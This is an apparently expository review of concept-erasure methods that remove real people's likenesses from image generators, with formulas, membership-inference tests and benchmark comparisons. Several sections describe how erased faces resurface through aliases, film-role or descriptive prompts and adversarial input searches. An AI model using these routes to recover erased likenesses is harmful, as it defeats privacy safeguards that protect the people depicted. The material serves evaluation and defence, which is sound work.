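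NAMESAKES is also unrepresentative, since 938 of its 1,269 people are labelled White and 757 are labelled men. In Flux1-Dev, the two measures explained 44 percent of the variance in likeness for men but only 15 percent for women. In SDXL-Base, they explained 60 percent for White people and 39 percent for Black people, yet the classifier separated real from invented names best for Black people, with an AUC of 0.96. This may be because the face-recognition network gives noisier likeness scores for some groups, which would lower the explained variance without necessarily affecting the AUC.

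Fame is an even worse guide to whether a model knows a person if the developer rewrites the captions. Some developers replace web captions with descriptions written by another AI model, which might turn an actress's name into "a smiling woman in a red dress". The training data then has as many images of her as before but no captions that name her, so the generator has nothing to connect her name to her face. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) notes that celebrities' names in Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about three million pictures, were deliberately replaced with words such as "actor".

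FLUX draws celebrities poorly, and some users suspect that Black Forest Labs rewrote the model's training captions or removed names from them. Alper and colleagues describe this as informal speculation. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) mentions "deidentification" as a way of limiting personal data in the FLUX family, but the company doesn't say whether this applies to names in captions.

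### Tests that need photographs or the model's weights

Someone who has photographs of a person can test whether a model recognizes the person instead of whether it can draw them. Hintersdorf and colleagues did this with CLIP, the kind of model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They gave it up to 30 photographs of a person and 1,000 possible names, and recorded which name it matched to each photograph. They repeated this with 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If CLIP matched the correct name to most of the photographs under at least one phrasing, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

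The largest CLIP model tested identified about three in five of the people named in only 25 to 50 of the 400 million captions in one LAION dataset. For smaller models trained on 2.8 million pictures, with a controlled number of each person, ten pictures were enough to identify about two people in three. One of these models identified a quarter of the people who appeared in only one picture.

CLIP can evidently connect a name to a face from far fewer pictures than the few hundred Stable Diffusion needs to produce a recognisable likeness, presumably because choosing the right name from a list requires much less information than drawing the face. A person could therefore fail the NAMESAKES test even if the text encoder still holds some information about them.

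A positive result on the recognition test is fairly reliable. With the LAION models, the test never wrongly identified anyone as part of the training data, although only eight of the people tested were absent from that data. With the smaller models, where 100 people were absent, the test's false-positive rate was below 1.8 percent.

This kind of test can also check a developer's privacy measures. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon (2025) audited CLIP models whose developers had blurred faces in the training pictures. Given ordinary headshots, one model still yielded the correct names of 36 percent of the people tested, at 95 percent precision. That share fell to 2 percent when the researchers cropped the headshots tightly to the face, so the model apparently relied heavily on hair, clothing and other details around the face.

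A tester who has the model's weights does not need photographs. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, repeatedly adjusted random noise until CLIP scored it as a match for a name. They did this 100 times per name and measured how much the results differed, using the same formula as dispersion. Names from the training data should give more consistent results than gibberish. Guessing would be right half the time. The method was right more than 90 percent of the time for CLIP models with an older type of image network, but only about 69 percent for those with a newer type, the vision transformer.

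Oddly, the method's accuracy was almost the same whether the models had trained on one picture of each person or 75. If it measured how well a model knows a face, 75 pictures should improve accuracy considerably. The method may be good at detecting that a name was in the training data, but it seems a poor guide to how often the name appeared there.

Membership inference tests whether a particular photograph was in the training data. This is different from testing whether a model can produce a person's likeness, since it can generate a famous face without having trained on a given picture of it. Existing membership tests usually check how well the model removes noise from the photograph, and according to *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026), they become much less reliable for pictures that appeared rarely in training. *Difficulty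 Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a negative result doesn't prove the picture was absent.

### Checking a person before and after erasure

Alper and colleagues suggest that future work could evaluate erasure methods, but they didn't try this. Their measures would suit this purpose. Before editing the model, a tester could use these measures to score pictures generated for the person's name and for a few dozen similar invented names. If the person's scores look like those of the invented names, the model probably can't draw the person from their name, and the tester shouldn't later count that person as a successful erasure.

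If the scores clearly differ, the tester can repeat the procedure on the edited model. After a successful erasure, the real name should score like an invented one. The tester also needs new pictures for the invented names, because an edit that makes all faces more alike would lower dispersion for every name. The number of pictures per name has to stay the same, since the highest dispersion for unrelated faces is 0.75 with four pictures but 0.95 with twenty. Four pictures are probably too few for a decision about one person, and Alper and colleagues warn against relying on their test alone for a single name.

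The test could mistake a successful erasure for a failure. Many erasure methods redirect the name to a replacement, such as "a person" or another celebrity. If the edited model draws that other celebrity every time, the face is consistent and may be distinctive, so the name still appears to be known. Only comparison with a photograph of the erased person would show that the likeness is gone. A consistent face doesn't have to belong to a real person. *MagicNaming* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explores a "name space" derived from celebrities' names in which every point corresponds to a specific identity. Shared names cause a similar problem. If a model draws only the basketball player for "Michael Jordan", a private citizen with the same name would also appear to be known.

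Damage to the model can have the opposite effect, because badly distorted faces may differ from each other as much as invented people do. Pictures without a face are also a problem, because NAMESAKES excludes a name if any of its four pictures has no detectable face. After erasure with ESD, at least a quarter of pictures had no detectable face. If these failures were independent, all four pictures would have a detectable face less than a third of the time, and the rule would exclude most of the erased people.

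Even a clean result shows only that the model no longer links the person's name to their face. The test doesn't cover nicknames or film roles, and it can't rule out that an attacker could recover the face.

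## How erasure methods separate a name from a face

Most erasure methods aim only to break the link between a person's name and their face. They edit a trained model and usually need just the name, so nobody has to find the person's pictures in the training data. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) distinguish this goal from unlearning, which tries to imitate a model that never saw the concept. They don't attempt that because a model may have learned the concept from a large and unknown part of its training data.

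### Training against the model's own guidance

Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), aims to make pictures rarer the more they look like the erased person:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $c$ is the name, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability, according to the original model, that the name fits the picture, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bayes' rule turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

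$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

ESD trains the edited model to predict $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ when the prompt is the name. The target is computed from two of the original model's predictions for the same noisy image, $\epsilon_{\text{name}}$ with the name as the prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{none}}$ with no prompt. Classifier-free guidance normally amplifies the difference $\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}$, but ESD multiplies it by $\eta$ and subtracts it from $\epsilon_{\text{none}}$. With $\eta = 1$, the target is as far from $\epsilon_{\text{none}}$ as $\epsilon_{\text{name}}$ is, but in the opposite direction.

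ESD's training program keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The model being edited partly generates an image from the name, and the frozen copy makes predictions for that image with and without the name. The program combines these two predictions into a target, then adjusts the edited model's weights to reduce the squared error between its own prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, with one image each time. ESD needs no photographs because the original model already contains all the information it uses about the person.

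The method has two main versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed traces of it from pictures in other artists' styles, whereas ESD-x mainly affected prompts that named him. When erasing a person, ESD-x is therefore less likely to damage other people's faces, but it does not change the layers that render the erased person's face.

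ESD is still a common baseline. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x for only 200 steps per erasure, at ten times the original learning rate. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models, a newer type of generator that predicts a velocity instead of noise. That version also penalises attention from image regions to the name's tokens.

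One weakness of ESD is that it trains the model away from a name without specifying what the name should produce instead. The difference between the model's predictions for "Barack Obama" and for an empty prompt reflects his features, but also that the picture shows a man, or a person at all. Training away from all of this may explain why ESD often produces pictures without a face. ESD also trains only on the name it is given. *CRCE* (2025) criticises it for ignoring related concepts, both those that should be erased with the target and those that should be kept.

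### Solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training loop with a formula. Their method, UCE, changes only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a token's vector into a key and a value. For each old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$, it looks for a new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

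$E$ contains the text-encoder vectors $c_i$ of the names to erase, and $P$ contains the vectors $c_j$ of the names to preserve. Each erased name gets an anchor, a replacement such as "a person", whose vector is $c_i^*$. The target $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for that anchor. The first sum therefore penalizes the new matrix when its output for an erased name differs from the target, and the second penalizes it when its output for a preserved name differs from the old matrix's output.

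This is ordinary least-squares regression with names as the data points, so it has an exact solution:

$$W = VC^T\left(CC^T\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $C$ are the vectors of the erased and preserved names. The columns of $V$ are their desired outputs, $v_i^*$ for an erased name and $W^{\text{old}}c_j$ for a preserved one. The superscript $T$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The product $VC^T$ pairs every input with its desired output, and the inverse corrects for overlap between the inputs. That inverse exists only if the vectors cover every dimension, so the version of UCE in *Empty SPACE* (2026) adds a third term that guarantees it. Farashah and colleagues report that the edit takes about two seconds, compared with about 40 minutes of training for ESD.

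When a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the anchor's last token. The vectors of the other words in the prompt go through the same matrix, but no term in the objective constrains the results. Large numbers of edits also start to interfere with each other. When Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles, a score for how well ordinary pictures matched their captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1 after 100 erasures and to 21.1 after 500.

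### What an edit leaves of an alias

A simplified example, meant purely as an illustration, shows why erasing one name may not erase another. Suppose an edit removes the direction of a single name from the matrix:

$$W' = W(I - cc^T)$$

Here $c$ is the name's vector, scaled to length one, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The new matrix turns the erased name into zero. Now take an alias $a$, also of length one, whose cosine similarity to the name is $s$. The new matrix gives

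$$W'a = W(a - sc), \qquad \lVert a - sc \rVert = \sqrt{1-s^2}$$

Erasure removes the part of the alias along the erased direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's name have a similarity of 0.96, so erasing one would leave the other with $\sqrt{1-0.96^2} = 0.28$, or 28 percent, of its length. A description such as "the actress who plays Maeve in Westworld" would keep about 95 percent if its similarity were only 0.3.

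With an anchor whose output is $v^*$, the corresponding edit gives

$$W'a = W(a - sc) + s\,v^*$$

The other spelling now produces 96 percent of the anchor's output plus a small remainder of its original output, while the description produces 30 percent of the anchor's output and keeps nearly all of its original output.

These percentages measure a vector's length, not how much of a likeness survives. The remaining 28 percent may carry almost none of the likeness if the matrix derives the face mainly from the direction the two spellings share, but much more could survive if it relies on what distinguishes them. Two vectors can also be similar for reasons unrelated to identity, such as a shared surname, so a stranger's name with a similarity of 0.96 to the erased name would lose as much of its vector as the alias does.

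An edit can protect that stranger by acting only on the 28 percent that distinguishes the two names. But it then has to be about $1/0.28 \approx 3.6$ times as large to move the erased name the same distance.

SPEED, a successor to UCE, imposes this kind of protection exactly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, prove that UCE's compromise between erasing and preserving leaves some error on the preserved names, which grows as the number of erased names increases. They collect the preserved vectors in a matrix $C_0$ and find every direction at right angles to all of them, the *null space*. If $P$ now denotes the projection onto that space, an edit of the form $\Delta P$ can't affect a preserved name, because $\Delta P C_0 = 0$. SPEED then chooses

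$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W + \Delta P)C_1 - WC_* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

where $C_1$ holds the erased names and $C_*$ their anchors. The last term keeps the edit small.

The difficulty is that every independent name on the preserved list uses up a direction:

$$\dim(\text{null space}) = d_0 - \operatorname{rank}(C_0C_0^T)$$

The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so preserving 700 independent names would leave only 68 directions in which to erase anyone. SPEED therefore makes a trial edit with no protection, measures how far each name it should preserve moves, and protects only those that move more than average. It also adds slight variations of those names to protect nearby vectors. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities in five seconds this way.

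If the preserved list contains a film title or a character's name that brings up the erased person's face, SPEED's exact protection means that prompting with the title or name will still produce the face.

### Many people at once

*MACE* addresses another leak, in which information about a name spreads to the other words of the prompt. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector contains information from the tokens before it, so in "Thandiwe Newton at a party", the vectors for "at a party" can carry information about her. In one demonstration, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy after the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's vector.

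MACE needs only a list of names and works in three stages. The first stage applies a least-squares formula, much like UCE's, to the words around the name. For example, it maps the key and value of "party" in a prompt about the erased person to the key and value the word has when a generic term replaces the name. The second stage sets the targets for the name itself.

There, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each person, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a large one. The original model draws eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program marks where the subject is. Training then reduces

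$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l}\lVert A^i_{t,l} \odot M \rVert_F^2$$

where $S$ is the set of the name's tokens, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the map of how strongly each part of the image attends to token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $M$ is the marked region. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two maps point by point, and $F$ means that the squares of all entries are added up. Parts of the image that should become the face thus learn to ignore the name.

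The training concentrates on steps 200 to 400 of 1,000, where step 1,000 is pure noise. By step 400, the identity is becoming clear. At noisier steps, the face could still become Paul Walker's or Paul Wesley's, so changing those steps could damage the model's images of everyone called Paul.

Finally, MACE merges the LoRAs by solving another least-squares problem for a single matrix that gives each name the output its own LoRA would have given. It does this because a weighted average of the LoRAs would dilute each person's edit.

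All three stages depend on the name or its surrounding words, so a description that never uses the name is an obvious weak point. The second stage also depends on the model being able to draw the person. If it can't, the eight pictures show strangers, and training suppresses the name's influence on those pictures. Because MACE relies on the denoising steps, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as inapplicable to autoregressive image models, which produce a picture piece by piece.

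### Choosing the anchor

UCE and SPEED need an anchor for every erased name, and early work often used one generic anchor for everyone. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested alternatives on everyday objects. Anchoring a concept to its synonym did little damage to other concepts but barely erased the target. Unrelated anchors worked about as well as an empty prompt. Anchoring to a closely related concept, such as one dog breed to another, preserved other concepts best.

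Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, found a similar trade-off with ten objects, landmarks and cartoon characters. They kept everything but the anchor the same and measured the relative drop in the model's response to the erased concept and to similar ones:

| Type of anchor | Examples for "cat" | Drop for the erased concept | Drop for similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same thing | kitten, house cat | 0.04 | 0.014 |
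| Looks alike | tiger, lynx | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Generic or empty | animal, empty prompt | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| Sibling | rabbit, wolf | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| Unrelated | chair, airplane | 0.25 | 0.045 |

Sibling anchors, which belong to the same category as the target but have a clearly different identity, erased the target more thoroughly than generic anchors did and caused slightly less damage to similar concepts. Unrelated anchors erased the target most thoroughly, but they caused about twice as much damage to similar concepts as sibling anchors did.

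SELECT automates the choice. A language model proposes siblings, and BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, checks how much each one has in common with the target. For a target $c$ and a candidate $a$, the overlap is

$$U(a,c) = \frac{S(a,c)}{S(c,c)}$$

where $S(x,c)$ is the average probability BERT gives to words associated with $c$ when it reads a sentence about $x$. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest overlap. It then puts each into typical prompts in place of the target and picks the one that makes the most natural sentences, as judged by a language model. Usually it adds the runners-up to the preserved list.

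Under the instructions, the anchor for a celebrity should be another celebrity, preferably from the same profession but not a relative or frequent collaborator. When SPEED used these anchors instead of "a person", a detector recognised the erased celebrities about half as often. Zhang and colleagues did not add the runner-up anchors to the preserved list in this test, because some of them were also due to be erased.

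Using real people as anchors creates a new privacy problem. The actress Lupita Nyong'o appears about 15 times in the study's list of 100 celebrity anchors. If the edit works as intended, prompts for about 15 other people will tend to produce her face. A generic anchor such as "a person" may erase less thoroughly, but it doesn't attach anyone else's likeness to the erased name.

### Editing the text encoder

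TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, leaves the image network alone and changes only the text encoder. A language model writes ten prompts about each person, plus five anchor prompts for each that keep the scene but leave the person out. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a token's vector which kind of prompt the token came from. The text encoder learns to fool it by minimising

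$$-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_t \log\left(1 - D(h_t^c)\right) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_t\left(1 - \cos(h_t^a, \tilde h_t^a)\right)$$

Here $h_t^c$ is the vector of token $t$ in a prompt about the person, $h_t^a$ is the vector of token $t$ in an anchor prompt, and $n_c$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of tokens in the two prompts. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a token came from a prompt about the person, and $\tilde h_t^a$ is the original encoder's vector for the anchor token. The first term moves the vectors of prompts about the person towards those of the anchors, and the second keeps the anchor vectors from moving. For celebrities, the weights $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{pres}}$ were 0.1 and 1. Training took about five seconds in the paper's efficiency comparison.

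A theorem supports the idea. If $R_c$ is the probability that a prompt about the person still produces their face, and $R_a$ is the same probability for an anchor prompt, then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

where $d$ measures how well the best available classifier can tell the two kinds of encoded prompt apart. If the encoded prompts are indistinguishable, the image network can't treat them differently. But the guarantee applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as those in the theorem, and an unusual nickname may lie far from the ten training prompts.

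TEA uses anchors more loosely than UCE does. The anchors give the discriminator examples of harmless prompts, and no prompt about the person has to match a particular anchor. In a test that erased nudity, the researchers replaced anchors that described clothing with the original prompts minus the offending words, and the erasure worked almost as well. When the researchers aligned only the words that described nudity, the erasure worked much less well against one set of attacks. This agrees with MACE's finding that the rest of a prompt also carries the concept.

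The image network can still draw the face, so a vector that bypasses the edited encoder may bring it back. Anyone with the model's files could also restore the original encoder, since Stable Diffusion 1.4's is public. TEA therefore suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether a little retraining on the person's pictures would restore the face.

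### Training against unlisted prompts

None of these methods can list every phrase that leads to a person. Adversarial training instead searches for working inputs and erases them one after another. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe it as two alternating steps:

$$\min_{c_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left[\lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{adv}}) \rVert^2\right], \qquad \min_\theta\ L_{\text{era}}(\theta; c_{\text{adv}})$$

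The first step keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed. The program adds noise $n$ to a picture of the erased concept, usually one generated by the original model, to get $z_t$. It then adjusts the input $c_{\text{adv}}$ until the edited network $\Phi_\theta$ predicts that noise well, which means the input still helps the model draw the concept. The second step changes the weights with an erasure loss $L_{\text{era}}$ so that this input stops working. The two steps then repeat.

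AdvUnlearn, a widely used method of this kind, builds on ESD and adds a penalty for changes to retained concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that it withstood attacks best when it edited the text encoder. RECE applies the same idea to closed-form edits, alternating them with a search for a vector that still produces the concept.

The search makes training slow. AdvUnlearn took about 15 hours in Farashah and colleagues' comparison, even though it estimates the average over noise from only one random sample per search step. Yin and colleagues searched partly erased models for Van Gogh's style, nudity and churches. The pictures matched the target concept with an average score of 26.2 with 100 samples per search, 25.0 with ten and 23.8 with one. Their method uses one sample but keeps the input close to the original name in the text encoder's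 space, which raised the score to 24.7 and cut the training time to about four minutes per concept.

Staying close to a person's name may be a drawback because the search can cover misspellings but could miss a film role the person played. The search also uses no photographs of the person, so it can only look for a face that the original model already generates.

### Where the number of pictures could matter

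None of these formulas includes the number of training images of a person. UCE, for example, uses only the old matrix and some text vectors, so it would edit two models with identical weights in the same way even if one had trained on 50 pictures of a person and the other on 50,000. The other methods would too, given the same prompts and random noise. Frequency can therefore affect erasure only through the weights that training produced, or through people's choice of names and prompts to erase.

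| Method | What stands in for the person | How frequency could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | The difference the name makes to the noise prediction | A better-known face may add more to that difference |
| UCE and SPEED | The distance between the name's output and the anchor's | A little-known name may already behave much like "a person" |
| MACE | Eight pictures drawn by the original model | For a rare person, they may show strangers |
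| TEA | Ten prompts about the person | Ten prompts may miss many of a famous person's associations |
| AdvUnlearn | Pictures drawn by the original model from the name | For a rare person, the search may look for the wrong face |

Training frequency could affect erasure most directly through the strength of the original link between name and face. If a model has learned that link from tens of thousands of training examples, 1,000 steps of ESD may weaken it without breaking it. With a rare name, ESD has almost no face to subtract, so it mostly subtracts whatever else the model associates with the name. For UCE, researchers could test this effect without generating pictures, by checking whether $\lVert W^{\text{old}}c - W^{\text{old}}c^* \rVert$ grows with image count among the 400 celebrities whose training images have already been counted.

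How widely the association is spread through the network may matter too. Zhang and colleagues copied cross-attention layers, one at a time, from an erased model into the original and measured how much each weakened the concept. For celebrities, a single layer out of 16 accounted for 72 percent of the total effect on average, compared with about 25 percent for objects and artists' styles. That contrast may come partly from measuring the groups differently. The published averages imply an original response of about 0.95 for celebrities but 0.3 for the other two groups, so the researchers probably used a recognition rate for celebrities and a similarity score for the rest. A recognition rate can drop sharply when one layer pushes the likeness below the detector's cut-off, which would make the effect look concentrated in that layer.

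The comparison among the 100 celebrities avoids that problem. Celebrities whose effects were more widely spread tended to keep more of their likeness after erasure (correlation 0.37). All 100 are famous, so the comparison doesn't show whether frequency makes an association more concentrated or more spread out.

Aliases can also preserve a face after an edit removes only the person's main name, because each alias can keep part of its vector. Famous people tend to have more of these, including nicknames, titles and film roles. But how the pictures are divided among the names may matter more than the total number, so a person with one name might be easier to erase than someone with just as many pictures spread across several. For example, erasing only "Thandiwe Newton" would target a spelling with far fewer training examples than "Thandie Newton", although the two vectors are similar enough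 that the edit should affect both.

A person may also be harder to erase if the training pictures show them in varied contexts. Someone photographed at premieres, in courtrooms and on beaches may become linked to many other words, while 5,000 copies of one publicity photo would raise the count but add little variety. After Zhang and colleagues erased "blood", a prompt with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodlike stains. The title of a film might similarly bring back its erased star.

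Frequency could also matter for people nobody asked to erase. In Bui and colleagues' tests, erasing one concept mostly harmed similar ones. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote", which got worse whatever the researchers erased, even when they erased Taylor Swift. The model had drawn both objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time before any erasure. Two objects are weak evidence about people, but a model might also lose a likeness it had barely learned when a developer erases somebody else.

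## Erasing well-known people: success rates, indirect prompts and harm to others

An edit meant to erase one person can leave that person's likeness in the model and damage other people's. *MACE* introduced a test of 200 celebrities that measures both problems, and later studies have used it to compare methods.

### The 200-celebrity test

In the full version of the test, researchers erase 100 of the celebrities and try to keep the other 100. The edited model then draws each person 25 times, using five prompts that ask for a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and a picture at a public event. The GIPHY detector names the face in each picture. Erased accuracy, $A_e$, is how often it still names the erased people correctly, and retained accuracy, $A_r$, is how often it names the others correctly. A harmonic mean combines the two:

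$$H = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-A_e} + \dfrac{1}{A_r}}$$

After MACE's edit, the detector recognised the erased people 4.31 percent of the time and the others 84.56 percent of the time. The score is therefore

$$H = \frac{2}{1/0.9569 + 1/0.8456} = \frac{2}{1.045 + 1.183} \approx 0.898$$

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a method can't score well by doing nothing or by ruining every face. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.07. The detector recognises only 93.88 percent of that model's pictures of the people to keep, so an edit that erased everyone on the list and changed nothing else would score about 0.97.

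*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on this test. The paper's own method, ANT, steers the model away from a name only in the later denoising steps, when the details of a face take shape. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Method | Erased people recognised | Kept people recognised | Harmonic mean | Pictures with a clear face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96.5% | 93.9% | 0.07 | 98.8% |
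| Forget-Me-Not | 92.2% | 90.8% | 0.14 | 99.4% |
| ESD-x | 27.8% | 27.9% | 0.40 | 80.9% |
| ESD-u | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0.56 | 47.2% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.9% | 0.55 | 71.8% |
| RECE | 2.4% | 23.7% | 0.38 | – |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 0.90 | – |
| MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% | 0.90 | 98.2% |
| ANT | 4.3% | 88.1% | 0.92 | 98.2% |

The paper prints 0.46 for ESD-u, but its own accuracies give 0.56.

After ESD-x, the detector recognised erased and kept people equally often, because the edit removed about 70 percent of the likenesses in both groups. ESD-u scored better on erased accuracy, but fewer than half of its pictures had a clear face. Forget-Me-Not, an early method that weakens the model's attention to a name, barely erased anyone when it had 100 people to remove.

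The harmonic mean also doesn't measure damage to pictures of anything other than celebrities. SPEED and MACE have almost the same score, but their FIDs differ widely. FID is a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. On ordinary captions, it was 14 for the unedited model, 13 after MACE, 45 after SPEED and 107 after UCE.

In a smaller test, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, erased ten celebrities at once, including Margot Robbie, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Instead of the GIPHY detector, they used a vision-language model to compare each picture with a reference image of the person and rate the resemblance from 0 to 4. Across five existing methods, the average ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 4 to 29. When they trained the same methods with the name in ordinary phrases, such as "Henry Cavill waving",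 instead of on its own, the averages fell to between 3 and 14. These ratings aren't comparable with the detector's accuracies, because a vague resemblance gets one or two of the four points but counts as successful erasure if the detector gives the wrong name.

### What the choice of celebrities hides

*MACE* tested only people whom the detector recognised in over 99 percent of their original portraits. This excludes, for example, someone with 500 training pictures whom the model draws recognisably half the time, so the test can't show whether a partly learned face is easier or harder to erase than a well-learned one.

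The people who did qualify may still differ greatly in how often they appear in the training data. A detector that only gives a name can't distinguish a good likeness from an excellent one, so two celebrities could both pass the 99 percent filter even if one has fifty times as many training pictures. If frequency makes a face harder to erase, the edit might erase that celebrity less completely, but the published scores would not show this because they are averages over 100 people.

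With 25 pictures of each of 100 people, an erased accuracy of 4.3 percent means that about 108 of the 2,500 pictures were still recognised. That could be roughly one picture per person, or it could be every picture of four people and almost none of the other 96. If those four were the most photographed people on the list, frequency would matter a great deal, but the average would be the same.

Scores for individuals would help, but 25 pictures are too few to judge reliably whether one person has been erased. A model that still draws someone recognisably 10 percent of the time would have a 7 percent chance of producing no recognisable picture in 25 attempts. Researchers could generate several hundred pictures of each person and match the names to the image counts that Verma and colleagues collected for 400 celebrities. Those counts come from the data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4.

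### Asking for someone without the name

Every prompt in the 200-celebrity test contains the person's name, which the erasure methods also train on. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts that identified a person by a film role, a company or a title instead of by name. It erased five celebrities, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the GIPHY detector recognised the person.

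| Person | What the prompt mentioned | No edit | Ablating Concepts | MACE | RealEra | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Lawrence | Katniss Everdeen in *The Hunger Games* | 82.1 | 48.2 | 26.0 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Elon Musk | The founder of SpaceX and OpenAI | 43.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom Cruise | Ethan Hunt in *Mission: Impossible* | 20.7 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | Jack in *Titanic* | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
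| Mariah Carey | "Songbird Supreme" | 0.7 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The results for DiCaprio and Carey say almost nothing about erasure, because their prompts hardly ever produced their faces in the unedited model.

When the prompt used Lawrence's name, the detector recognised her in only 0.5 percent of MACE's pictures, but when the prompt used the film role instead, it still recognised her in about a quarter. Liu and colleagues' method, RealEra, also erases random points near the name in the text encoder's space, in the hope that some of them correspond to related phrases. It cut the rate for the film-role prompt to 11.6 percent.

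After UCE erased Lawrence, she was not recognisable in any pictures from the film role, but recognition of the 100 people on MACE's keep list fell from 97.4 to 76.8 percent. ESD left her recognisable in 1.5 percent of pictures from the film role and cut recognition of the others to 49.6 percent. MACE blocked the film role less effectively than UCE or ESD, but recognition of the others stayed at 95.5 percent. Weaker blocking did not always go with better recognition of other people. Ablating Concepts, which trains the model to treat a name like its anchor, did worse than MACE on both measures.

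Surprisingly, none of these methods left a recognisable face when the prompt described Musk as a founder of two companies, even though they all trained on his name. If the description's vector had little in common with his name's, a simple edit to the name should have left most of it unchanged. The two vectors may be closer than the wording suggests. The description may also have produced only a weak likeness to begin with, so that a small change was enough to push it below the detector's cut-off.

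Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, avoided the problem with the DiCaprio and Carey prompts by using indirect prompts that already worked on the unedited model. They tested 11 methods on Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel. Abe's prompt came from GPT-4o, which got up to five attempts to write one that produced him without using his name. The prompts for the other three came from an existing collection. The score for each picture is

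$$M = \lambda \cos\left(E(x), E(x')\right)$$

where $x$ is a picture from the unedited model, $x'$ is one from the edited model, and $E$ turns a picture into a vector. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if two AI checks both find the person in $x'$, and otherwise 1. A score near zero therefore means that the person usually still appears. A high score means that the person has gone but the rest of the picture is similar.

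All 11 methods passed a similar check for all four people when the prompt contained the name, but three failed on Trump when it didn't. ESD scored 0.00, SalUn 0.01 and Ablating Concepts 0.02, while the other eight scored between 0.58 and 0.76. These three scored at least 0.64 on Abe, Watson and Merkel. Indirect prompts were much more effective at bringing back Van Gogh's style, for which nine of the 11 methods scored 0.02 or less. A phrase such as "starry night" seems to be enough to evoke a style, but the model may depend more on a name to produce a particular face.

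Pham and colleagues tested celebrity erasure with eight levels of prompts, all of which included the name. The simplest was just the name, and the next few added an action, a companion and an increasingly detailed scene. The last three asked for close-up, half-body and full-body pictures. The standard versions of ESD and two other methods did best on the bare name, which they had been trained on, and noticeably worse on longer prompts. Versions trained on varied phrases did slightly worse on the bare name but better on most of the other levels. Short test prompts can therefore make an erasure look more complete than it is in ordinary use, even when users include the name.

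In their only indirect test, they described the video game character Mario as a stocky Italian plumber with a red hat and a thick moustache. Training on varied phrases made one method better at resisting this description. It is unclear how well this result applies to real people, because Mario always wears the same costume, which is easy to describe in a sentence, whereas a sentence about an actor's nose and jaw would fit thousands of people.

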